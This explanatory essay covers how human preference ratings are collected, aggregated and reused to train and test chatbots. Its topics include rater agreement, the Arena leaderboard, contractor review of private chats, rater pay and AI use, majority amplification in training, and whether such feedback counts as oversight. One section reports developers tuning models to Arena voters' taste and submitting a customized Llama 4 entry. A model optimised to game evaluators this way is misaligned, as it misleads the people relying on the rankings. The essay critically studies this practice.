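A kappa of 0 means the raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. On the same assumption about chance, the 63% agreement between Anthropic's crowdworkers and researchers corresponds to a kappa of only 0.26.

Without this correction, agreement rates from the two kinds of labelling are hard to compare. Suppose two people check 1,000 messages for threats. Each flags 50, and they give the same verdict on 950. Their 95% agreement is well above 73%, but two people who each flagged 5% of messages at random would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²). Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.47, almost the same as before. Most of their agreement is on plainly harmless messages, and each person flagged only 25 of the 50 messages the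 other did.

If raters labelling photographs had a kappa of 0.46, the agency would usually revisit its guidelines. When raters compare replies, the same figure might come from careless raters, two replies of nearly equal quality, or people who want different things. One way to tell these apart is to show the same rater the same pair again some days later, with the replies in the opposite order. If two raters disagree and each chooses the same reply again, they probably differ in taste. A rater who picks the left-hand reply both times is probably not reading closely.

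A high kappa doesn't prove the labels are right, either. If the guidelines give the wrong deadline and every rater follows them, kappa will be 1.

### Shared firms, raters and labels

Scale AI became known for labelling images for self-driving cars and later supplied some of InstructGPT's raters. Its experience carried over because finding, testing and scheduling people is much the same job whatever they are judging. Lambert writes that such firms are in short supply, plan their workforces weeks or months ahead, and favour large or famous customers. Some buyers have received the data they ordered only after threatening legal or financial action. With so few suppliers, a developer and an outside group testing its model could easily hire the same raters.

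InstructGPT's contractors wrote example answers, ranked the model's replies and carried out the main evaluations of the finished model. Their rating form combined ordinary data labelling with labelling for alignment training. For each reply, a rater gave a score from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply contained violent content or made something up. The same rater then ranked all the replies. The yes-or-no answers are ordinary classification labels and could have been used to train a content filter.

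Safety labels are especially easy to reuse. If a rater marks a message as a request for help with violence, developers can use that label to train a filter to block such messages and a chatbot to refuse them. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company can use chats to improve Claude with the user's permission, and it can also use chats flagged for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, which detects breaches of its usage policy.

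Using one definition of harm for both the filter and the chatbot keeps them consistent, but it can also make them fail together. Suppose the guidelines treat any mention of violence as a request for it. If a tenant writes that their landlord has threatened to hit them, the filter might block the message. If the message gets through, the chatbot refuses to help. A company that counted these as two independent safeguards would overestimate its protection against mistakes.

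### When the test audience supplies the training data

Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, is a website that ranks models by visitors' votes between anonymous replies. Each vote produces a question, two replies and a winner, which is the kind of record used to train a reward model. Arena also uses the same Bradley–Terry formula, but scores models instead of individual replies.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed about two million votes and found that some developers received much more of this data than others. They estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. To test how useful the data was, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, each with a different share of examples from Arena. Using GPT-4o as the judge, they then compared each version's answers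 with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112%, but general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues see this as a sign that developers can overfit to Arena. Arena objected that the experiment used an AI judge instead of human votes and so doesn't show that a model would gain as much in the live ranking.

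That objection is fair. ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the live ranking, but the correlation might weaken for a model tuned to Arena's questions. The small fall in MMLU is also weak evidence of harm, because it was larger with 30% Arena data than with 70%. Still, the experiment shows that training on one audience's conversations helps a model with that audience's questions, which is an advantage in the ranking even if the developer never sees the questions that will decide it. Some developers may also benefit from repeated questions, since 7.3% of those asked in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

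Developers can also gain by testing many versions privately and releasing the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta in one month before it released Llama 4. When many versions are tested, part of the highest scorer's lead is luck. Arena estimated this effect at about 11 points after 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and noted that it disappears as new votes arrive. Both sides have a stake, since several of the study's authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the ranking.

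New votes remove the effect of luck, but the developer keeps whatever it has learned about the voters' taste. In April 2025, Arena said that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a "customized model to optimize for human preference", in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Voters had judged the entry honestly, but it was a different model from the one people could download. Arena then added the publicly available version to the ranking.

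The same conversations still serve both purposes. Arena shares conversations from tests of unreleased models with the models' developers to help improve them, according to its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. Arena labels the resulting scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. It tells visitors that their conversations may go to developers and into public research datasets, after it removes identifying details.

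*How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?* proposes giving all the data to everyone, so that no developer has a private advantage. This would make the contest fairer, and smaller developers would benefit most. But if every developer trained on the voters' conversations, the ranking would increasingly measure how well each had learned to please those voters. A chatbot company might want to know that, but a tenant couldn't use the ranking to find out which model gives the right deadline.

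### Who reads the conversations?

Arena's visitors know they are taking part in a test, but many users of an ordinary chatbot probably don't realise that a rater may read what they write. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) used leaked documents and real prompts to describe how OpenAI has contractors read users' chats. The company is hiring hundreds of these contractors. Some see whole conversations, and their guidelines are meant partly to make ChatGPT less sycophantic and less inclined to present itself as human.

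A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several replies that ChatGPT has generated. The summary is useful for quality control. For example, if one rater thinks a tenant wants to know the law and another thinks the tenant wants a letter to send, they may prefer different replies even though they share the same standards. An adjudicator could see from the summaries where the disagreement began.

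The contractors don't see usernames, but Cox reports that a "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It outlines what the person has used ChatGPT for and, in some cases, where they may live. Some users had asked the chatbot to keep what they wrote private. This review is separate from OpenAI's checks for users who are planning to hurt someone. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review to improve its models.

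OpenAI runs the conversations through a version of its Privacy Filter before contractors see them, and the guidelines require contractors to escalate any personal information that remains. The filter is a product of ordinary labelling. It classifies pieces of text into eight categories, such as names, addresses, phone numbers and passwords, and masks them. According to OpenAI, the public version finds about 98% of the personal information in a standard test. If that rate held for chats and misses were independent, the filter would miss at least one detail in about 18% of conversations that contained ten.

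Some identifying information doesn't fit any of the categories. "I'm the only midwife on the island and my landlord runs the pub" contains no name, address or number, but anyone who lives there would know who wrote it. OpenAI warns that the filter can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references, and that it isn't an anonymisation tool.

Removing more would protect users better but make the ratings worse. A rater who doesn't know that the tenant lives in Scotland can't tell whether a reply applies the right law. Meta has faced the same trade-off. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but that contractors on projects to personalise its AI may have access to some of it.

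Two days after Cox's report, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were and let outside companies review millions of chats without consent.

### What can users switch off?

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's page on training and a Google help page describe the settings for personal accounts. Business accounts have separate terms, which usually exclude training by default.

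| Product | Training on conversations | What continues when the user says no |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | On unless the user turns it off | A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can release the whole conversation for training |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Depends on the user's choice | Chats flagged for safety review can train safety models |
| Gemini | Depends on the Keep Activity setting | Google still uses chats to respond and to protect its users, sometimes with human reviewers |

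The ChatGPT setting has other limits. OpenAI says that opting out applies only to new conversations. The company may also train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive cybersecurity work, even if the user has opted out. Temporary chats stay out of training unless the user saves them, after which they follow the account's normal setting.

The choice also affects how long companies keep the data. AINews' *Anthropic Privacy Update* reports that Anthropic asked consumer users to decide by 28 September 2025 whether to allow training on their data, and that it keeps the data for up to five years if they do. If users delete a conversation, Anthropic won't use it in future training.

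Google handles human-reviewed chats differently. It disconnects each chat from the user's account before reviewers see it, which hides the user's identity from them, and then keeps the chat for up to three years. Notebookcheck reports that deleting the account's activity doesn't delete these copies. Disconnecting the chats therefore also prevents users from deleting them.

None of these settings lets users choose separately whether their conversations may be used in tests as well as in training. OpenAI says it will use the data that API customers choose to share for both purposes. The difference matters a good deal to anyone interpreting the test results, though users may not care about it.

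### One mistake in both training and test

A shared pipeline lets a developer recruit and train one group of people, who will use words such as "harmful" in the same way whether they are labelling messages or comparing replies. Mistakes are also quicker to fix, because a team that finds a bad guideline can trace it to every dataset that used it.

While testing its Privacy Filter, OpenAI found labelling errors in the benchmark. Correcting them reduced the share of masked text that counted as a false alarm from about 6.0% to about 3.2%, so nearly half of the apparent false alarms were probably mistakes in the benchmark. But OpenAI was correcting a test of its own filter, and someone checking a model's apparent errors is more likely to notice labels that wrongly count against the model than labels that wrongly count in its favour.

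The main danger is a mistake that enters both the training data and the test. Suppose the guidelines state the wrong deadline for challenging a deduction, and 20 of 100 test questions depend on it. Before training, the model gives the right deadline for ten of these and the guidelines' deadline for the other ten. After training, it gives the guidelines' deadline for all 20. It answers 70 of the remaining 80 questions correctly both times, so its test score rises from 80 to 90 while the number of answers that are actually correct falls from 80 to 70.

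| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Score when raters follow the guidelines | 80 | 90 |
| Answers that are actually right | 80 | 70 |

The test shows a ten-point gain when the model has become ten points worse. More raters or new questions wouldn't reveal the problem, because everyone would mark the answers by the same wrong deadline.

When developing InstructGPT, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four and tested how well they predicted the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose judgements they had trained on. They had clearly learned more than a few people's habits. But all five groups worked on the same project under the same instructions, so this test couldn't have exposed a fault in those instructions.

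The two may well have shared one pipeline. When InstructGPT was asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors that might matter. OpenAI's researchers noticed this kind of hedging while using the model themselves. They suspected it arose partly because OpenAI had told raters to reward humility about what is known, which may have led them to favour replies that hedged.

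Properly separating training from evaluation would mean keeping the questions, raters, guidelines and access to the results separate. OpenAI partly did this with InstructGPT. It put each customer's prompts in either the training or the test data, but not both. It also brought in raters who had supplied no training data, though they came from the same suppliers. The guidelines differed in one important respect, because raters put helpfulness first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

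Training and test labels might not be independent even if they come from separate suppliers. The same freelancers may work for both, or raters at both firms may secretly consult the same chatbot, which some contractors have lost their jobs for doing. Access to the test is also hard to control, because developers who try 30 versions on the same hidden questions and keep the best are learning from those questions, even if nobody reads them. A test therefore needs new questions from time to time, and somebody outside the training team should decide when to use them.

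Independent guidelines are probably the most valuable of the four, because a second group of raters with the same instructions will repeat the same error. But two sets of guidelines will sometimes disagree because their writers value different things, and somebody has to separate those cases from mistakes. This is easy for legal deadlines. A lawyer who has never seen the guidelines could check 50 of the trained model's answers. About ten would depend on the deadline, and all of those would be wrong.

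## Whose judgement do the ratings express?

When raters follow guidelines that give the wrong deadline, their labels record someone else's mistake. The source of a preference is harder to trace. If a rater picks the shorter of two replies to the tenant, the reason may be personal taste, an instruction to favour brevity, or a time limit too short to read the longer one. The developer gets the same record in each case, and the reward model learns from it in the same way.

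### From the client down to the rater

*Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (Miceli, Schuessler and Yang, 2020) describes several weeks of fieldwork at two companies that label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. The client usually sent instructions, annotators applied them, and reviewers and quality analysts checked the results. Annotators took doubts to a reviewer, who could pass them to a team leader, then to the quality department and finally to the client. Staff at both companies defined quality in much the same way, as doing what the client expects.

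A reviewer in Buenos Aires remembered feeling certain of an interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded, "I had been wrong all along." Another client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station, but a quality analyst explained that the team tried to guess what the client would value most. In Sofia, a client asked annotators to sort photographed faces into seven ethnic groups, including Caucasian, Chinese and Korean. The annotators found this easy and didn't question the list, so their labels reflected the client's idea of which groups exist as well as their own judgement of each face.

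In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) found the same pattern in 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients of three platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina. They argue that the instructions reflect the clients' worldviews, and that poverty leaves workers little choice but to follow them. According to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026), a report on Posada's later book, some Venezuelan workers earned as little as 50 cents an hour, and most didn't know who they were working for or what the work was for. Workers who don't know the purpose of a label can hardly point out when an instruction defeats that purpose.

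Both studies predate ChatGPT, and comparing two replies leaves more to a rater's judgement than outlining a dent in a car door. But a developer's views also affect the ratings through recruitment. OpenAI, for example, chose InstructGPT's raters partly because they agreed with its researchers.

### Pay, time limits and unclear standards

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* studies the working conditions of raters and other data workers in the United States. It was produced by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and its research partner TechEquity. They surveyed 160 workers in 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. They recruited through social media and workers' networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to take part. The results show that the problems workers reported exist, but not how common they are across the industry.

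The median respondent earned $15 an hour. Only 14% said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear, and only 13% said they never received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. More than two thirds had to finish each task within an estimated time, and over half of those said the estimate was often too short for accurate work. One worker described being paid for five minutes to check a video that could last three hours. Someone on $15 an hour who spends ten minutes on a task paid as five earns $7.50 an hour for it.

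A rater in that position has good reason to judge by features they can see at a glance, such as length or a confident tone, instead of reading both replies properly.

Reviewers can also override the judgement of experts. A former worker for Outlier, a labelling platform, said that a reviewer who didn't know the subject had marked down their work on business, their area of expertise. Instead of handling such appeals properly, managers advised workers to do more tasks to raise their average. The worker also said the projects "were subjective but they like to say it is objective." If the reviewer's mark stands, the dataset contains the reviewer's opinion, credited to an expert.

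Some specialists earn far more. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports rates of $150 an hour or more for lawyers, programmers and others who train models through brokers such as Mercor and Outlier. Better pay makes it easier for them to take the time to read carefully, but Bianet describes even these workers as easily replaced, which gives them little incentive to challenge a client's guidelines.

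### When a chatbot writes the label

A rater can also save time by letting a chatbot do the judging. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media on 22 September, reported that firms had dismissed multiple contractors on OpenAI projects for doing this. The report draws on internal documents and interviews with three contractors, one of whom admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

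Contractors who review other contractors' work look for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, punctuation typical of AI and very fast work. Their instructions are to "Judge the overall pattern, not one clue." They may not use AI detectors, which one of the documents calls unreliable, or any other AI tool, including Grammarly. They also may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide. Banning detectors avoids dismissing people because of a detector's error, but the secrecy leaves an innocent contractor with no specific evidence to answer.

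Mercor, which had hired two of the contractors, replied that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects. It said it invests heavily in detection and removes any expert as soon as it confirms a breach.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various unnamed AI companies, admitted to choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst output. This contractor doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of other raters, and the arithmetic mostly supports that. Suppose 80% of honest raters prefer the better of two replies, and one rater in twenty always picks the worse one. The better reply still leads, though its share falls from 80% to 76% and its lead in reward from 1.39 to 1.15. A rater who does this could do more harm on a specialised question that only one or two people rate.

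The most direct measurement of AI use by crowd workers comes from Prolific, a platform where researchers recruit people for surveys and experiments. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 workers to records of 712,930 submissions. ChatGPT contributed to only 1% of the submissions, although 68% of the workers had used it on at least one. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Workers were paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 decided cases in which the visible instructions banned AI.

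About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers. Preference labels take the same form, so Prolific's optional AI detector, which checks only open-ended text, does not check them.

The 1% could be too low, because most of these workers also used other chatbots, and Sehgal and colleagues didn't collect those histories. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly. AI use was more common on longer and better-paid tasks, so rates among expert raters may well be higher, although commercial firms also watch for AI use more closely.

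Estimates from single tasks are much higher. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, estimated that 33% to 46% of workers who summarised research abstracts on Amazon's Mechanical Turk used AI. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) found that about a third of workers on Prolific used it for the same kind of task, which a chatbot does well and quickly.

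Suspected AI use also varies widely by platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave the same five-minute survey to about 50 people on each platform. They couldn't confirm AI use, but based on clues such as pasted text, they suspected it in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. A developer who learns only that people rated the replies therefore doesn't know how much of the judgement was human.

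### How 60% becomes 98%

Even if every rater is careful and honest, the developer still has to combine their judgements. Suppose 60% of people prefer a brief answer about deposits and 40% prefer a long one. The Bradley–Terry model then fits a reward gap of

log(0.60 / 0.40) = log 1.5, or about 0.41

For the optimal policy with β = 0.1, dividing this gap by 0.1 and then taking the exponential multiplies the odds of a brief answer by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. A model that wrote brief and long answers equally often before training will answer briefly about 98% of the time afterward.

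Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove the general rule for two replies. A reply's trained probability is proportional to its starting probability times p^(1/β), where p is the share of people who prefer it. From an even start, the rule gives these results:

| Share of people who prefer brief answers | Brief answers at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
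|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.01, 98% of the model's answers would follow the preference of even a 51% majority. A large minority's preference can therefore almost disappear from the model's answers, although the raters only said which of two replies they liked better.

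The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training may not do, and that nothing in the prompt reveals which kind of answer a user wants. It also assumes that the starting model is equally likely to give each reply. As explained earlier, a reply with a large enough initial lead can stay ahead even when most raters prefer another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the starting model favours one reply so heavily that this overrides what the raters want.

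Most importantly, the example treats disagreement as a difference in taste. If one reply instead gives the right deadline and 60% of raters spot it, the developer would want to turn that 60% into 98%. Slocum and colleagues accept that favouring the majority can help by removing noise, since much of the disagreement among raters is probably random. Standard methods handle differences in taste and factual mistakes the same way, because they treat raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as errors around a shared truth (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026, *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*).

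Training amplifies small biases in the same way, which makes AI-written labels more worrying than random clicks, because chatbots may tend to prefer the same kind of reply, while random clicks favour neither. Suppose people split evenly between two replies, while chatbots pick the longer one 90% of the time. If chatbots wrote 1% of the labels, the longer reply would win 50.4% of comparisons, and a model trained with β = 0.1 would give it 54% of the time. If they wrote 10%, it would win 54% of comparisons, and the model would give it 83% of the time.

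Choices don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to another, so the majority's favourite can also be the less useful answer on average. Suppose the 60% rate the brief answer 10 out of 10 for usefulness and the long one 9, while the 40%, who need the details, rate the brief answer 2 and the long one 10. The brief answer wins the vote even though its average rating is 6.8 and the long answer's is 9.4.

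*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss by dividing the best achievable average usefulness by the average the trained model achieves, which gives about 1.4 in this example. The paper assumes that the more useful people find a reply, the more likely they are to choose it. People with stronger preferences then choose more consistently, so the worst losses are smaller than they would be if everyone always picked their favourite, as they do in this example.

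The result can also depend on which other replies people see. Halpern and colleagues explain that a reward model with unlimited data and no restrictions on its scores ranks replies by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative, which voting theorists call the Borda count. Suppose the developer adds a padded version of the long answer. The 60% rank the replies brief, long, padded, and the 40% rank them long, padded, brief.

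| Reply | Wins against brief | Wins against long | Wins against padded | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Padded | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer now gets the highest reward, although no rater has changed their mind about the brief one. Whoever chooses which replies to compare can therefore change the outcome without influencing any rater.

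### Who answers, and what they get to choose from

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine early models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 opinion-poll questions. Models tuned on human feedback had moved towards the views of liberal, educated and wealthy people. All nine models poorly matched the views of people over 65, widowed people and Mormons.

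OpenAI's untuned davinci model gave answers about equally similar to those of liberals and very conservative people, scoring about 0.77 for each group on a scale where 1 means identical answers. The feedback-tuned text-davinci-003 was less like either group, scoring 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. It also gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. Such near-unanimity would be expected if training amplified a modest majority, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause, and these models are too old to show what current ones do.

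Later projects sought ratings from a wider range of people. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who rated replies from 21 models in conversations on topics they chose. Participants received no guidelines on what made a reply good, so the scores reflect their own judgement much more directly than most commercial labels do. Each score is linked to a profile of the person who gave it. The sample still leans towards White, Western and educated people, and everyone in it speaks English.

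Asking more people isn't enough if the replies they choose from are all alike. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples chosen to represent each country. Participants chose among replies that the researchers had written or selected to express different values, such as religious tradition or secular reasoning. Their preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, their answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

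Developers usually collect preferences by sampling sets of up to four replies from a model. For traditional values, and for values that stress economic and physical security, Zhang and colleagues found that 60% to 80% of these sets contained no matching reply. A rater who wanted such a reply could only choose the least bad alternative, and the reward model would learn that choice as a preference. Asking one model to write four replies that "represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with a traditional reply from 15% to 60%. The team then used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons.

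GPT-4o classified the models' answers, so the evidence itself also depends on an AI's judgement. Its accuracy was 80% to 91% on replies whose values the researchers already knew. Errors at that rate could change the 41% figure, but they are unlikely to explain why nearly all the English answers fell on the same side of both value scales.

*PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) went further and generated the comparisons from existing survey data. The dataset has about 500,000 synthetic preferences for 20 countries. Training on it brought models up to 27.7% closer to a country's survey profile than strong alternatives did, and 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan judged the resulting replies more representative of their national values. The method covers populations that labelling firms seldom recruit. However, the survey respondents never saw a chatbot's reply, so a model had to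 infer from their general values which reply they would choose.

User feedback has the opposite problem. The people are real users, but they select themselves, like the few who gave hearts to Meta's chatbot. Suppose the 40% of tenants who like long answers click three times as often as the rest. They then supply two thirds of the clicks, and a developer who counts clicks will think most tenants want long answers. A million more clicks would only make the developer surer of this. Asking a random sample of users, including those who never click, would do more to correct the error.

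### Can training keep the minority's view?

Developers can't tell whose judgement the ratings express unless they store individual judgements. An average score of 3 could mean that everyone found a reply mediocre, or that half loved it and half hated it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for releasing each annotator's own labels and gives the example of HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that first contained only average scores and later added the individual ones.

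*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training several reward functions instead of one, so that if 60% of people prefer one reply to another, about 60% of the functions score it higher. To estimate that share, a developer needs several people to judge the same pair, which costs more than using one. Even with ten raters, the estimate of a true 60% share has a margin of error of about 30 percentage points, so the method has to pool information across similar questions.

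Slocum and colleagues change the policy's training instead. They split the KL penalty into two parts, one that keeps the model close to its starting point and one that controls how varied its answers are. With the variety setting at 1, a model that started out giving short and long answers equally often would end up answering briefly 60% of the time and at length 40%. In practice, they got the best results between this setting and ordinary training, possibly because matching the raters' proportions exactly also preserves their mistakes.

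Giving answers in proportion to people's preferences doesn't necessarily satisfy more people, though it may sound fair. Suppose 60% of tenants want brief answers and the rest want long ones. If the model answers briefly 98% of the time, about 60% of tenants get the kind they want. If it answers briefly 60% of the time, at random, only 52% do (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), because the long answers often go to people who wanted brief ones. Variety is more useful when someone asks for ten story ideas, or when one answer can set out several views.

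For length and tone, a personal profile like those in Meta's experiments works better, because it lets the model give each tenant the kind of answer they prefer. Guessing from group membership is less reliable. Santurkar and colleagues found that telling a model to answer like a member of a particular group brought only modest improvements. Profiles also need limits, because one that records a tenant's politics could be used to tell them whatever people with those politics like to hear.

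Public input acts earlier, on the rules that raters or AI judges apply. Kirk and colleagues asked every PRISM participant to write instructions for how a model should behave. Participants often mentioned factual accuracy, professionalism, a human manner and avoiding harm. On a scale of 0 to 100, they rated the importance of qualities such as factuality and helpfulness at 86 to 89 on average, with little disagreement. They rated the importance of a model reflecting their own values at 54 on average, with wide disagreement. People in a public consultation would therefore probably agree quickly on rules that few developers dispute, and disagree about the rest.

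People's stated principles correlated only weakly with the qualities they credited when rating real conversations, though Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may partly explain this. Halpern and colleagues write that a written constitution itself combines people's preferences, and someone still has to decide what happens when its principles conflict. But people drafting a rule can find a compromise that a vote between two replies would miss, such as answering briefly and then offering the details. They can also argue with one another before deciding, which raters working alone cannot do.

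### The case for firm guidelines

Developers have good reasons to overrule raters' raw preferences on some questions. If 60% of raters wrongly believe that a landlord may never deduct anything for a scuff, then by the arithmetic above, a model trained on the ratings would repeat the error 98% of the time. A guideline that requires raters to check the law can prevent this. Guidelines can also protect people the majority would overlook. Most raters might see a line about help for disabled tenants as clutter, even though a few tenants need it badly. Santurkar and colleagues also point out that matching a group's opinions more closely isn't always desirable, for instance when those opinions are racist.

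Clear instructions help the raters too. The annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia tended to feel overwhelmed without them, and a rater with five minutes per task has no time to work out their own standard for a good answer. Users can also criticise written rules if the developer publishes them.

This argument is strongest for facts, safety and the rights of third parties, and weak for length and tone, where a developer who imposes one style has no better claim to be right than the tenant who dislikes it. On contested questions, such as whether the law should favour tenants more, a guideline can require the model to present the main positions fairly. But someone still has to decide which positions are the main ones, and at present that is usually the developer.

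Miceli and colleagues suggest that every dataset come with a record of whose product the labels serve, who chose the categories, who settled disagreements and who decided whether a label was correct. If a tenant's adviser noticed that a model was giving the wrong deadline, the developer could use this record to find the person who wrote that deadline into the guidelines, instead of retraining several hundred raters who had only followed them.

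## Can an organisation count this feedback as its human oversight?

A leaking pipe has ruined the tenant's laptop, and the tenant claims for it on a home-contents policy. The insurer has bought access to a general-purpose model that reads each claim file and drafts a decision letter. An adjuster, the employee who decides claims, can send, change or discard the draft. Thousands of raters and users may have helped to train the model, but they did so before this claim existed, and none of them can affect the letter the tenant is about to receive. Their work is therefore a poor reason for the insurer to tell its regulator that people already oversee the model.

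### What the developer's feedback gives the insurer

The draft refuses the claim because the policy excludes damage from slow leaks. The letter is clear and polite and follows the insurer's template, partly thanks to the developer's feedback. But the refusal is wrong because the exclusion doesn't apply to leaks the policyholder could not have noticed, and according to a plumber's note in the file, the pipe is behind a tiled wall.

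No rater could have prevented this, because raters work from general guidelines and have never seen this insurer's exception or the plumber's note. At best, their ratings have made such mistakes rarer. The people who can block a release work for the developer and decide about a whole model. OpenAI's managers, for example, could have blocked the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. If the tenant complains, the insurer needs a named person who can explain the refusal and has the authority to reverse it.

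*InsClaimBench* (2026) gives some idea of how far good average behaviour goes in this kind of work. It tests models on 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims. For each claim, a model judges about 23 separate rules on average, such as whether the customer disclosed a relevant fact. In separate requests, it decides whether to pay and how much. These are the results for four of the six models:

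| Model | Single rules right | Every rule in the claim right | Decision to pay or refuse right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 37% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95% | 32% | 79% | 73% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 89% | 15% | 80% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91% | 15% | 74% | 48% |

With 95% accuracy per rule, 23 rules and independent errors, GPT-5.6 Sol would get every rule right in only about 35% of claims, which is close to what happened. A decision can still be right when the model misjudges a rule, and GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged at least one rule in about 60% of the claims it decided correctly. That matters to an insurer that has to give reasons, because a letter can give the right decision on grounds that the policy doesn't contain.

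The benchmark also includes versions of each claim with selected facts changed, as the plumber's note changes the tenant's claim. Some of these changes should have reversed a broader judgement, such as whether an exclusion applied. In those cases, models that had judged the original claim correctly got the changed version wrong 29% to 40% of the time.

Claims experts made the right decision on 97% of a sample, but they had the text of the rules in front of them and the models did not at that step, so part of the gap reflects missing local information that an insurer can supply. The synthetic files are also tidier than real ones, and the six models did not include the strongest ones now on sale. But even if a newer model got 90% of decisions right, about 100 of every 1,000 drafts would be wrong, and the insurer would still need someone to find out which ones.

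### Will a correction ever reach the model?

The adjuster spots the exception, rewrites the letter and pays the tenant. This usually happens inside the insurer's claims software, so the developer doesn't see it. The contract and which buttons the adjuster presses determine whether the developer could learn from the correction.

OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in, which they can do for one project or for the whole organisation. OpenAI says API customers can share data by giving feedback in the Playground, a page for trying out models. Anthropic's terms bar it from training on business customers' content, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, a summary of the version that took effect in June 2025. But Anthropic has reserved the right to use any feedback customers choose to give about its services. Anthropic's *Is my data used for training*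 adds that when a user clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it.

An insurer's managers may believe that the model is learning from their staff when none of the corrections leave the company. Or an adjuster who clicks thumbs-down on a bad draft may accidentally send a claimant's medical history to the developer, depending on the product and its settings. Somebody at the insurer therefore has to decide who may give feedback, and on which claims.

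Even opting in wouldn't guarantee much. Other customers' policies may have no such exception, so the correction, like the tenant's earlier message about Scotland, applies to only one user. A careful developer might well filter it out.

### Training on the organisation's own corrections

An insurer that wants its corrections to change the model's output has to arrange that itself. The quickest way is to add the exception to the instructions the model receives with every claim. The insurer can also fine-tune a model on its own corrections, or buy from a developer that tailors models to organisations, a service Cursor plans to offer.

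*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at Airbnb that used feedback from 40 customer support workers for fine-tuning. The workers saw two suggested replies to each customer's message. They marked which reply they preferred, whether they used it and why, which of the retrieved help documents were relevant, and what information was missing. They still decided what to send. Each case therefore provided both run-time oversight of one reply and training data for later ones.

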